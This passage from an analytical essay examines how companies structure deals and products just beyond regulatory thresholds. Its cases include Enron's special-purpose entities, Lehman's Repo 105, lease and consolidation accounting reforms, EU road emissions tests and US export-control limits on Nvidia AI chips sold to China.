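| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
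|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

The $628 million added for 2000 is about 5 percent of the $11.9 billion gap that Batson found. Most of Enron's missing debt was in other structures, so strict enforcement of the 3 percent test on these two companies would have revealed little of it.

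### Structures that did not depend on failing the test

Enron repeated the Rhythms idea on a larger scale in 2000 with four companies called the Raptors. Another Fastow partnership, LJM2, supplied outside equity so that Enron would not have to consolidate them. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors provided $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings. When Enron's shares and its investments lost value at the same time, the Raptors could not pay what they owed. Enron closed them in September 2001 and announced a $544 million charge the following month.

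Powers and colleagues believed that these deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. They objected to the deals regardless of the 3 percent test, because their accounting advisers told them that Enron could not properly use its own shares to offset losses in this way, whoever had supplied the equity. Meeting a percentage test therefore did not make a structure lawful, because other accounting rules still applied.

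Enron also borrowed through "prepay" deals that, as the SEC staff describe them, involved no percentage. A bank paid an intermediary for future deliveries of oil or gas, the intermediary paid Enron for the same deliveries, and Enron promised to buy the same commodity from the bank for a larger sum. The price risks cancelled out, so Enron had cash now and a fixed repayment later. That is a loan, but Enron recorded the cash as coming from its operations and the repayment as a trading liability. Each contract looked normal on its own, so an auditor had to read all three together to see the debt.

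### Who knew, and who advised

Andersen charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals, on top of its audit fees. It then had to audit structures it had helped to design. Enron's finance staff also had a personal interest in the deals. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and Kopper and a friend received more than $10 million for their $125,000 stake in Chewco.

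The evidence on intent is mixed. Powers and colleagues could not say whether Chewco failed the test through carelessness, bad judgement or self-interest, since Enron had every reason to meet it. But they found "substantial evidence" that Ben Glisan, an Enron employee who worked on the deal, knew Chewco did not comply (Salon, 2002).

The committee could not compel anyone to testify. Fastow, Kopper and Glisan refused to discuss most or all of the deals, and the committee saw only some of Andersen's working papers. One of its three members, Herbert Winokur, had sat on Enron's board during the deals, although he took no part in the findings about the board. Andersen dismissed the report as a "self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's leaders, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). This criticism is a fair reason to be cautious about how the committee divided the blame,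 but Andersen itself had agreed that Chewco and the Rhythms company failed the test.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Late in 1999, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to Fastow's partnerships just before reporting dates and later bought five of them back. Lehman did something similar every quarter with tens of billions of dollars of securities.

Banks borrow for short periods through repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for the same sum plus interest. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and the bank records a debt for the cash it received. To protect themselves against a fall in the securities' value, lenders at the time typically asked for securities worth about 2 percent more than the loan.

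Under an accounting standard that took effect in 2000, a bank could record a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the securities. A bank kept control if it had received enough cash to fund "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them. The FASB gave collateral levels between 98 and 102 percent as clear examples of keeping control, but did not set a threshold, and added that other arrangements typically fell well outside that guideline.

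Lehman based its internal policy on those examples, counting a repo as a sale if it handed over bonds worth at least 105 percent of the cash it received, or shares worth at least 108 percent (later 107). It reasoned that it could not buy back $105 of bonds with $100 and had therefore given up control of them. Lehman usually offered the extra collateral without lenders asking for it. It did so to get the accounting treatment, even though Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo with the same securities and largely the same lenders.

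Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that the deal was legally a sale. It could not get one under American law, so it used an opinion from the London firm Linklaters under English law. Its American businesses passed their securities to Lehman's London subsidiary, which carried out the deals.

Recording a sale did not reduce Lehman's reported borrowing until it used the cash to repay other debts. Valukas illustrates this with a simplified Lehman that has $800 billion of assets, $350 billion of which are collateralised loans to others, and $27 billion of equity. Its net leverage is

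(total assets − collateralised loans to others) / equity = (800 − 350) / 27 = 16.7

| After raising $50 billion | Total assets | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repo, cash kept | $850 billion | 18.5 |
| Ordinary repo, cash used to repay debts | $800 billion | 16.7 |
| Repo 105, cash kept | $800 billion | 16.7 |
| Repo 105, cash used to repay debts | $750 billion | 14.8 |

About a week later, Lehman borrowed the money again, took back its securities and returned to 16.7. The real amounts were close to those in the illustration.

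| End of quarter | Repo 105 | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

The timing of Lehman's Repo 105 loans is strong evidence of their purpose. Lehman had $23.6 billion in Repo 105 on 13 February 2008, $49.1 billion on 29 February, when the quarter ended, and $26.2 billion on 13 March. A bank that needed the money for its business would have had no reason to double its use of an expensive loan for a few days around each reporting date. Lehman also broke its internal rules against such spikes, including a limit of 120 percent of the month's daily average.

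Internal emails are further evidence of this. The day before the February quarter ended, a manager asked a colleague to move another $2 billion and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". Martin Kelly, the financial controller, told Valukas that the only motive was to shrink the balance sheet. He had also warned two chief financial officers that the practice could damage Lehman's reputation.

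### What the examiner concluded

Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with the accounting standard. The case against Lehman did not depend on that question, because Lehman had told investors it treated repos as loans, and it never disclosed the exceptions. In working papers for Lehman's audit, Ernst & Young had defined an item as material if it moved net leverage by 0.1. Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9.

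Valukas found enough evidence to support claims in court that Richard Fuld, the chief executive, and three chief financial officers had breached their duties, and that Ernst & Young had been negligent. He did not decide whether any of them were liable. Fuld's lawyer said Fuld did not know what the transactions were, according to Marketplace's *Lehman execs manipulated data* (2010).

Lehman's case also suggests that a principle may not prevent structuring. The accounting standard required a judgement about control, but Lehman treated the FASB's examples as a threshold and designed loans to fall just beyond it. Regulators who explain a principle with numbers may therefore create a threshold without meaning to.

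The number of other banks that did the same is unknown. John Coghlan, a former Lehman manager, recalled that the firm began using Repo 105 in about 2001 after noticing similar deals at its competitors. By late 2007, several Lehman employees believed Lehman was the only large investment bank still using such deals. One of them had asked a former colleague at Merrill Lynch, but Valukas did not check the other banks' records.

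## Experiments and rule changes: what happened when regulators replaced the threshold or the test

Lehman's managers worked under a single accounting standard, so their emails can't show what they would have done under another. Researchers have come closer to an answer by asking auditors about many clients and by giving accountants the same case under different rules.

### What auditors saw

In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (2002), Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms about clients they believed had tried to manage earnings. The auditors described 515 attempts. Managers tended to structure transactions to fit a standard when it was precise, but tended to leave the transaction alone and rely on a convenient judgement when it was vague.

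Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in these cases. An auditor has little basis for objecting to a lease at 89 percent when the threshold is 90, or to an estimate when the standard requires only that it be reasonable. Nelson and colleagues also found that managers tried to raise the current year's income more often than to lower it, but that auditors were more likely to reverse attempts to raise it. Auditors were also stricter with small clients.

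These answers suggest that a rule's precision affects how managers manage earnings at least as much as whether they do it. But the auditors all worked at one firm, answered from memory, and could not report what they had failed to notice. They may have noticed structured deals more often than slightly generous estimates, because structured deals leave a trail of documents.

### Finance chiefs and a borderline lease

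*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease that an accountant could defend treating either way. Some applied the old American test of 75 percent of the asset's life, and others applied the international wording of the time, "the major part" of that life.

The CFOs given the vague wording were less likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet. Among 96 professionals, 85 percent of the 47 given the vague wording recorded the lease as debt, compared with a clearly smaller share of the 49 given the percentage test. CFOs also agreed with one another more under the vague wording, which is evidence against the usual argument that fixed numbers make accounts comparable.

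The experiments also varied the strength of the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made CFOs more cautious under the percentage test but had no detectable effect under the vague wording. The wording may have mattered because CFOs with the vague standard, according to their answers afterwards, worried more that regulators would second-guess them and thought more about the economic substance of the lease. Under the percentage test, a CFO who keeps a lease at 74 percent can show the auditor the rule.

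Hunter, Rose and colleagues' *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* reviews other experiments with similar results. Psaros and Trotman (2004) asked participants whether one company should consolidate another, and slightly more decided against it when they had precise rules. Peytcheva (2018) showed participants a picture that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and paid them in a way that favoured "rabbit". Precise and vague guidelines produced the same answers when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people chose "rabbit" with vague guidelines than with precise ones.

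Real accounts show a smaller difference. Collins and colleagues compared 32 companies using American rules with 32 using international ones, and calculated the share of each company's leasing that was on its balance sheet. In 2009 the median was 3 percent under American rules and 10 percent under international rules. Ten of the American-rule companies had no leases on the balance sheet, as did four of the others. The two groups leased similar amounts overall, so the amount of leasing does not explain the gap. But most leasing stayed off the balance sheet in both groups, even under the international rules, which set no percentage threshold.

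### When managers exploited the vague wording

Hunter and colleagues repeated the lease case with 135 experienced preparers of accounts in the United States and Bangladesh, more than half of them CFOs, and also varied the terms of executives' pay. The fictitious company was about to narrowly miss its earnings forecast. Its executives received much of their pay in shares, which they could sell at any time in one version and only after five years or more in the other. The lease ran for seven years with an option for an eighth, and participants had to judge whether the option was cheap enough for the eighth year to count towards the term.

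Participants rated their choice from 1 (definitely off the balance sheet) to 10 (definitely on it). With the vague wording, the average was 6.9 when executives could sell their shares at once and 5.1 when they had to hold them. With the 75 percent test, the average was 0.8 higher when they had to hold them, a difference that could easily be chance. The vague wording therefore restrained people when pay rewarded short-term results and gave them more freedom when pay rewarded long-term ones.

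Hunter and colleagues attribute this to what each group had to justify. They argue that accountants who serve executives with long-term pay worry less about regulators, who look mainly for inflated short-term profits, and more about keeping long-term debts off the balance sheet. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Concern about economic substance accounted for some of the change, but fear of second-guessing did not in any group. The result also weakened (p just under 0.11) among people who took "the major part" to mean 70 to 80 percent.

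Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat vague wording as a cure. A principle works because people fear having to defend their judgement, so it should fail where that fear is weak. Similarly, in Schantl and Wagenhofer's model, a principle is unworkable when penalties are low. Participants in every group of Hunter's experiment also cut about $1 million from the research budget to help meet earnings targets, which no wording of a lease standard would have prevented.

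### The SEC's case for stated objectives

In a 2003 study, SEC staff recommended that accounting standards avoid percentage tests, and used mergers to illustrate the problem. American companies had been able to account for a merger in two ways. In a "purchase", the buyer recorded the other company's assets at the price it had paid for them and charged any premium against later profits. In a "pooling of interests", the companies added their existing accounts together, so there was no such charge.

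A merger had to meet twelve criteria to count as a pooling. One required the acquirer to obtain at least 90 percent of the other company through an exchange of shares, so a deal for 89 percent failed. Issuing a single restricted share to an employee at the wrong time could also disqualify a deal. Because two almost identical mergers could produce very different accounts, the staff described the comparability claimed by defenders of such tests as illusory. The FASB had already abolished pooling in 2001, so the 90 percent test no longer applied.

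The staff called their approach "objectives-oriented" to distinguish it from principles with no guidance. They did not present international standards as a model because they considered some too detailed and others too general. They also acknowledged that nobody could test the proposal directly before adopting it.

Melone (2004), in *United States Accounting Standards*, argued that the change would do little. The study never defined how much guidance is too much, and companies and auditors ask for detailed rules partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Detailed rules also make it harder for a company to shop around for an accounting firm that will approve the treatment it wants. The later history of lease accounting shows that Melone was right about the demand for numerical rules.

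### Consolidation after Enron

In 2003 the FASB replaced the convention that let Enron keep a company off its balance sheet if outsiders had put in 3 percent of the company's assets. Under the new rule, firms first had to check whether the company had enough equity to finance itself, and equity below 10 percent of assets was presumed to be too little. If the company didn't have enough, whoever would absorb most of its expected losses, or receive most of its expected gains, had to consolidate it.

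The word "most" also sets a threshold, at half of the expected losses. Many banks ran conduits, companies that bought loans with money raised from short-term debt, and promised to support them if they got into trouble. A bank could avoid consolidating a conduit by paying an outside investor to absorb just over half of its expected losses, which is a small sum if the loans are sound. If a $10 billion conduit had expected losses of $5 million (an invented figure), the investor would need to bear only a little over $2.5 million of them, and the bank would still carry almost all the risk of a disaster. Bens and Monahan (2008) found that North American banks reduced their conduits' borrowing after the rule, and that some paid for restructurings to avoid consolidation.

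Investors stopped buying conduits' debt in 2007, and banks had to step in. From 2010, the FASB required a firm to consolidate another entity if it had both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains. The rule sets no percentage for either condition. Citigroup alone added about $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet in January 2010, although much of this was credit-card debt that a separate exemption had kept off. American rules still use a 50 percent line to decide who controls an ordinary company, whereas the international standard refers to effective power.

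### Repurchase agreements

The FASB dealt with Lehman's Repo 105 by deleting the criterion Lehman had relied on. In 2012, American accountants stopped asking whether a bank holds enough cash to buy back its securities. If the bank has agreed to buy back the same securities at a fixed price before they mature, it records a loan, whether it handed over $105 or $150 of bonds for each $100 of cash.

This removed the benefit of choosing 105 percent, but a borrower can still look stronger by repaying debt for a few days around the reporting date. Munyan (2015) found that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from an American repo market at the end of each quarter. Many of their regulators measured leverage on a single day, while American regulators used averages over the quarter. A brief repayment does little to lower an average. If a bank cuts its borrowing by $50 billion for five days of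 a 90-day quarter, its average falls by less than $3 billion.

Companies outside finance do the same on a smaller scale. Kallen (2026), in *Hidden Leverage in Nonfinancial Corporations*, looked for companies whose interest bills were suspiciously large for the debt they reported. About 12 percent of listed American companies showed signs of substantial borrowing repaid before the quarter ended. Kallen also cites press reports from December 2025 of more than $120 billion in off-balance-sheet debt for building AI data centres.

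### Leases on the balance sheet

Since 2019 American listed companies have had to record almost every lease longer than 12 months as a liability. A lease with payments worth 89.9 percent of a $1 million machine's value used to add nothing to reported debt, and now adds about $899,000 in liabilities. The FASB kept two classes of lease and left the 90 percent line where it was, but removed most of the advantage of being just under it.

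The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the standards that most other countries use, went further. Under its standard, IFRS 16, a company that leases an asset no longer sorts its leases into classes (EY, 2017). This affects profits because an American operating lease costs the same amount each year, while under IFRS 16 the company records depreciation plus interest, a total that is higher in the early years. The figures below are for that same machine lease, with annual payments of $172,673 at 8 percent interest.

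| | American operating lease | IFRS 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability at the start | $899,000 | $899,000 |
| Cost in the first year | $172,673 | about $200,300 |
| Cost in the seventh year | $172,673 | about $141,200 |
| Exemption for low-value assets | No | Yes |
| Exemption for leases of 12 months or less | Yes | Yes |
| Rent that depends on sales or use | Not in the liability | Not in the liability |

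The old percentages are still used in American practice. The FASB replaced 75 and 90 percent with "the major part" of the asset's life and "substantially all" of its value, but according to Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840*, it also said that companies could keep using the old numbers. Companies report operating leases separately from finance leases, so staying under 90 percent can still help a borrower whose loan agreement counts only finance leases as debt. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin found in *Do Reporting Incentives and Consequences Change under the New Lease Accounting Standard?* that companies for which reported debt is especially costly still favour operating leases, but less strongly than under the old standard.

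### The twelve-month line and variable rent

The new standard created other thresholds. *The unexpected effects of ASC 842 on commercial real estate*, by the advisory firm RSM, pointed out that companies could avoid the issue entirely by moving to leases of 12 months or less. A company can't simply split a ten-year lease into ten one-year leases, because any renewal it is reasonably certain to use counts towards the term. What counts as reasonably certain is a matter of judgment, however, and a company that really does accept shorter leases risks losing the premises.

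Variable rent is another way to reduce the reported lease liability. Suppose a shop pays $100,000 a year for ten years. At 8 percent interest, its liability is about $671,000. If it instead pays $60,000 a year plus a share of sales expected to be $40,000, the liability falls to about $403,000, although the expected rent is the same. The FASB proposed in 2010 to include such variable payments in the liability but dropped the idea after companies said they could not estimate them reliably.

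Heese, Shin and Wang (2023), in *Variable Leases under ASC 842*, tested that claim and found that variable rent was about as predictable as fixed rent. A 1 percent rise in revenue came with a rise of only about 0.15 percent in variable rent, and when companies lost about half their revenue, variable rent fell by only about 7 percent. In 2018 variable rent made up 48 percent of lease costs at Delta and 77 percent at Southwest, airlines that pay for airport gates partly by traffic. Heese and colleagues estimate that counting variable rent as debt would add $281 billion to the debt of the companies they studied, or 7.7 percent for the average company.

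Researchers disagree about whether companies moved leases into these exemptions on purpose. Ma and Thomas (2023), in *Economic consequences of operating lease recognition*, found that companies reduced their long-term operating leases, used more short-term ones and bought more assets. Yoon (2021) compared companies with calendar financial years, which had to adopt the standard first, with companies that adopted it some months later. Operating leases fell among the first adopters, and short-term and variable leases rose enough to offset the fall.

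Heese and colleagues also found that commitments under operating leases fell by about 4 percent, but they attribute this to better record-keeping. Companies had to review their contracts to apply the standard, and may have discovered variable rent they had wrongly counted as fixed. As evidence, the researchers report that financially distressed companies, which they expected to have the strongest motive for hiding debt, did not reduce their commitments more than others.

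That test is weaker than it looks, because Yoon expected the opposite pattern. A given lease changes the debt-to-equity ratio most at a company with little debt, and Yoon found that the less indebted companies changed their leases. Finding no extra cuts among distressed companies is therefore compatible with both accounts. Christensen and colleagues add that companies shortened the period of their minimum payments, which reduces the recorded liability. Some companies probably did restructure their leases, but the total effect seems to have been a few percent. The exemption leaves out rent that companies were already paying, and this matters more than any shift into it.

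Earlier reforms that still let companies keep some leases off the balance sheet worked less well. Imhoff and Thomas (1988) found that after the 1976 American standard, companies that had relied on capital leases replaced many of them with operating leases. *Economic consequences of changes in the lease accounting standard* (Kusano, Sakuma and Tsunogaya, 2016) found a similar shift in Japan among companies that chose to apply a tighter standard only to new leases.

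### What happened when the debt became visible

Heese and colleagues estimate that reported debt-to-equity ratios rose by 21 to 25 percent after the American change, but credit ratings and measures of share risk moved only slightly. Investors had evidently already allowed for most of the leases. Companies also have good reasons to lease that are unrelated to accounting. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Caskey and Ozel found that business strategy was the main reason for choosing operating leases, and owners can recover leased assets more easily if the user goes bankrupt.

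Kallen found much larger effects among the 17 percent or so of companies whose balance sheets changed most. They cut capital spending by about 25 percent and research by 14 percent relative to other companies, and became more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief. They also did less of the borrowing that is repaid before a quarter ends, so exposing one kind of hidden debt seems to have reduced another. Ma and Thomas had found none of the harms managers predicted, but Kallen notes that their data stopped in 2019. The pandemic began just after that and hit shops and airlines, which lease heavily, especially hard, so it could explain part of the fall in investment.

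Seven years on, most complaints about IFRS 16 concern cost and clarity. In July 2026 the IASB (2026) finished its decisions on a review of the standard and planned a project to make it cheaper to apply, particularly the rules for recalculating liabilities and choosing interest rates. EFRAG (2026), which advises the European Commission on accounting, reported that some investors had told the IASB that lease payments were hard to trace through the cash flow statement, especially where variable rent is large.

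### Testing cars on the road

European regulators responded to the diesel scandal mainly by changing the test. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass emissions tests on public roads as well as in the laboratory. In the road test, a car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes and covers roughly equal distances in town, on country roads and on motorways. Engineers can't predict the car's second-by-second speed in ordinary traffic, so software like Volkswagen's would have no fixed speed profile to match.

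The limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the European Commission multiplied it by a "conformity factor" to allow higher emissions on the road. The dates below are for new models, and the rules applied to other new cars later.

| From | Conformity factor | Allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
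| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory's, which justifies some margin. A factor of 2.1 went well beyond that and was meant to give manufacturers time. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that only the EU's legislators could change. The EU's General Court agreed in December 2018 and annulled the factors, but left them in force temporarily. In January 2022 the European Court of Justice overturned that judgment because the cities had no standing to sue. It did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

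Emissions fell sharply, even with generous factors. Germany's environment agency estimated in 2017 that diesels approved under the 80-milligram limit emitted 507 milligrams on the road, over six times as much. Models approved under the new test have mostly measured below 100 milligrams on the road. Fines and lawsuits also gave manufacturers a reason to cut emissions, but these began in 2015, and many diesels approved between then and September 2017 still emitted several times the limit. This timing suggests that the new test was the main cause.

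The road test covers only temperatures from −7 to 35 °C, with a more lenient calculation at the extremes, and excludes very aggressive driving. A manufacturer could still pass while weakening emissions controls outside those conditions, but the European Court of Justice, in its rulings on thermal windows, has treated most such weakening as a defeat device.

### A new laboratory test and a fuel meter

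Europe replaced its laboratory test for fuel consumption with one that runs longer, at higher speeds, and leaves less room for adjusting the car. The gap between official and actual fuel use shrank, but the ICCT found from German drivers' reports that it then grew from about 8 percent for cars registered in 2018 to 14 percent for those registered in 2022.

The changeover also let manufacturers get easier future carbon dioxide targets by declaring higher emissions, because the targets depended on each manufacturer's results in the new test. In 2018 the Commission found that manufacturers were declaring emissions on average about 4.5 percent higher than they had measured. Legislators then based the targets on measured values.

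Since 2021 every new car in the EU has also had to carry a meter that records its lifetime fuel and electricity use. These meters revealed the gap between official and real-world emissions for plug-in hybrids. The Commission has since lowered the assumed share of battery driving used to calculate their official emissions, with one cut from 2025 and another due from 2027. The first cut raises the official figure for a plug-in BMW X1 from 45 to 96 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, without any change to the car.

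### Checks on cars in use, and Euro 7

A manufacturer can prepare the car it submits for approval more carefully than the cars it sells. European rules therefore require tests on customers' cars up to five years old, which accredited outside laboratories can also carry out. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered the year before. The Commission can order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 a vehicle, so the national authority that approved the car no longer decides alone whether to act.

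Euro 7, the EU's latest emissions standard, extends this approach. It was adopted in 2024 and applies to new car models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. The Commission had proposed cutting the diesel limit for nitrogen oxides to the petrol limit of 60 milligrams, but legislators kept it at 80. More significantly, cars must monitor their own exhaust, warn the driver when emissions are too high and store the data. They must also meet the limits for eight years or 160,000 kilometres, up from five years or 100,000. Manufacturers will write the monitoring software, and it is too early to know whether on-board monitoring works.

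The United States, by contrast, has loosened its rules on fuel use. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing federal fuel economy standards to zero, though the standards still exist. In February 2026 the EPA repealed all federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and states and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. The repeal did not cover nitrogen oxides, and defeat devices remain illegal. New cars are still approved on the basis of laboratory tests, although the EPA told manufacturers in September 2015 that it might also test cars in any conditions that drivers could reasonably meet. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems and would rely on civil penalties.

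### Which remedy worked

The evidence is strongest for widening the test, because researchers could measure the harm before and after. Diesel emissions on the road fell by about four-fifths, even though the legal limit did not change. The kind of widening also matters. The improved fuel test was still a fixed laboratory procedure, and manufacturers began to optimize for it within a few years.

Moving the threshold has the weakest record. Japanese carmakers shifted vehicle weights to match the new thresholds, and banks got around the "most of the expected losses" test much as Enron had got around the 3 percent test. A new threshold catches products near the old one only until designers have had time to adjust.

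Removing a threshold works well when everything on both sides of it then gets the same treatment. Nobody structures a merger to qualify for pooling any more, and no American bank gains by offering 105 percent collateral. Replacing a number with a phrase while keeping two treatments is much less reliable, because people tend to attach a number to the phrase, as they did with "substantially all" at Lehman and again under the new lease standard. There is little evidence on harm here. Researchers can count the liabilities that appear on balance sheets, but they have no direct measure, comparable to an exhaust reading, of whether investors now make better decisions.

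Checks on products in use are the hardest to design around, because the firm would have to change what the product does for customers. On their own, though, these checks only produce information. For several years, fuel meters showed that plug-in hybrids burned far more fuel than their official figures, but those figures stayed the same until the Commission changed the formula.

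## Computing-power limits on AI chips and AI models

Since October 2022 the United States has used fixed limits on chip speed to decide which AI chips companies can sell to China without a licence. The aim is to slow China's military use of AI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with products just under the limits, and did so again after the government changed them. Laws on AI models instead set thresholds by the number of operations used in training, and there is much less evidence about how developers respond to these.

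### The 600-gigabyte limit

The first limits came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached two limits at once, and BIS would normally refuse the licence. One was a processing performance of 4,800, where

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

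Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 times 16 is 4,992. BIS set the other limit, on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow links leave the chips idle.

The A100's links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links cut to 400 GB/s. It later did the same with the newer H100, cutting its links from 900 to 400 GB/s to make the H800. Nvidia had warned in August 2022 that the restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales at risk (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*).

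An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second claim mattered because the limit applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher speed, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A software lock that customers could remove would therefore not have been enough.

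Nvidia was right that the chips were legal, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them the same way. Unlike Volkswagen's diesels, an A800 works the same way in a customer's data centre as it would in a government laboratory, and Nvidia announced what it had changed. Smuggling is a separate matter. In December 2025 the Justice Department accused a network of illegally exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips.

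But the A800 and H800 kept all of the originals' processing performance, and BIS came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Evidence for this came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers had written communication software that hid much of the delay from the slower links.

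### The 2023 rewrite

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed altogether. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its processing performance reached 4,800, whatever its links. It also needed one at 1,600 if its performance density reached 5.92, where

performance density = processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

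The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.04. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) point out in *All In* that BIS set the limit just below that figure.

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. According to CSET, BIS didn't lower the performance limit to 1,600 for all chips because that would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. Nvidia's old V100, for instance, has a performance of 2,000 but a density of only 2.45, so the new control didn't cover it. Google's TPUv4 has a performance of 4,400, below the 4,800 limit, but its density of 7.81 brought it within the rule. Manufacturers also couldn't avoid the rule by putting several weak chips on one circuit board, because BIS counts the board as a whole.

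The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a band below the main limits, and exporters of chips in that band had to notify it and wait up to 25 days for a decision. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* states that the density limit was meant to "preempt future workarounds".

| Rule | Measured quantity | Limit | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
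| October 2022 | Processing performance and link speed | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Licence, normally refused |
| October 2023 | Processing performance | 4,800 | Licence, normally refused |
| October 2023 | Processing performance and density | 1,600 and 5.92 | Licence, normally refused |
| October 2023, lower band | Processing performance and density | 2,400 and 1.6, or 1,600 and 3.2 | Notification |
| January 2026 | Processing performance and memory speed | Below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB/s | Licence, decided case by case |
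| November 2026 | Total performance provided to Chinese companies from a data centre | Above 12,000,000 | Licence for chips going to that data centre |

Gaming chips that the manufacturer had neither designed nor marketed for data centres faced no control below 4,800 and only the notification requirement above it.

### The H20

On 6 November 2023, Goujon and Kleinhans read the new rules as a message to chipmakers not to bother designing chips for China, because regulators would catch up with them. They reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, had been considering a Chinese version of its own chips and that the rules had cut those plans short. Three days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023) that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and described the company as "perfectly straddling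 the line". In December, Nvidia added a gaming chip, the RTX 4090 D.

| Chip | Nearest limit | Chip's figure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Performance of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | Performance of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D | Performance of 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |

Four chips are far too few for a bunching study. But the manufacturer made each one for the only big market where the limits applied, and each stayed below a different limit in the rule, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

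The next table shows what Nvidia gave up each time and what it kept.

| Chip | Processing performance | Density | Link speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 (China) | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 (China) | 15,832 | 19.45 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 (China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |

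After BIS stopped measuring link speed, Nvidia restored full link speed in the H20 but cut processing performance by 85 percent, which made the chip poor for training large models. The 2023 rule therefore achieved much of its aim, unlike the 2022 rule.

The rule did much less to limit the use of models. To produce each word or word fragment, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed. The rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. Patel and colleagues found that one of the new chips would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. This omission became more serious as developers learned to improve answers by letting models work on them for longer, though it may have looked minor in 2023.

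The density limit also led to waste, for much the same reason that Japanese carmakers added steel to their cars. A chip with a total processing performance of 2,368 needs an area above 740 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2, so Nvidia could not have sold the same performance in a small, cheap chip without notifying BIS. The H20 has about the same area as the H100 but lacks most of the H100's processing capacity.

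### Licences in place of a line

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not control the H20 until April 2025, 16 months later, when a new administration told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The government relented in July, but by then Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases, and H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

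In January 2026 the United States went further and opened the way to exports of a much stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for chips with performance below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau was now measuring memory speed, which had made the H20 so useful.

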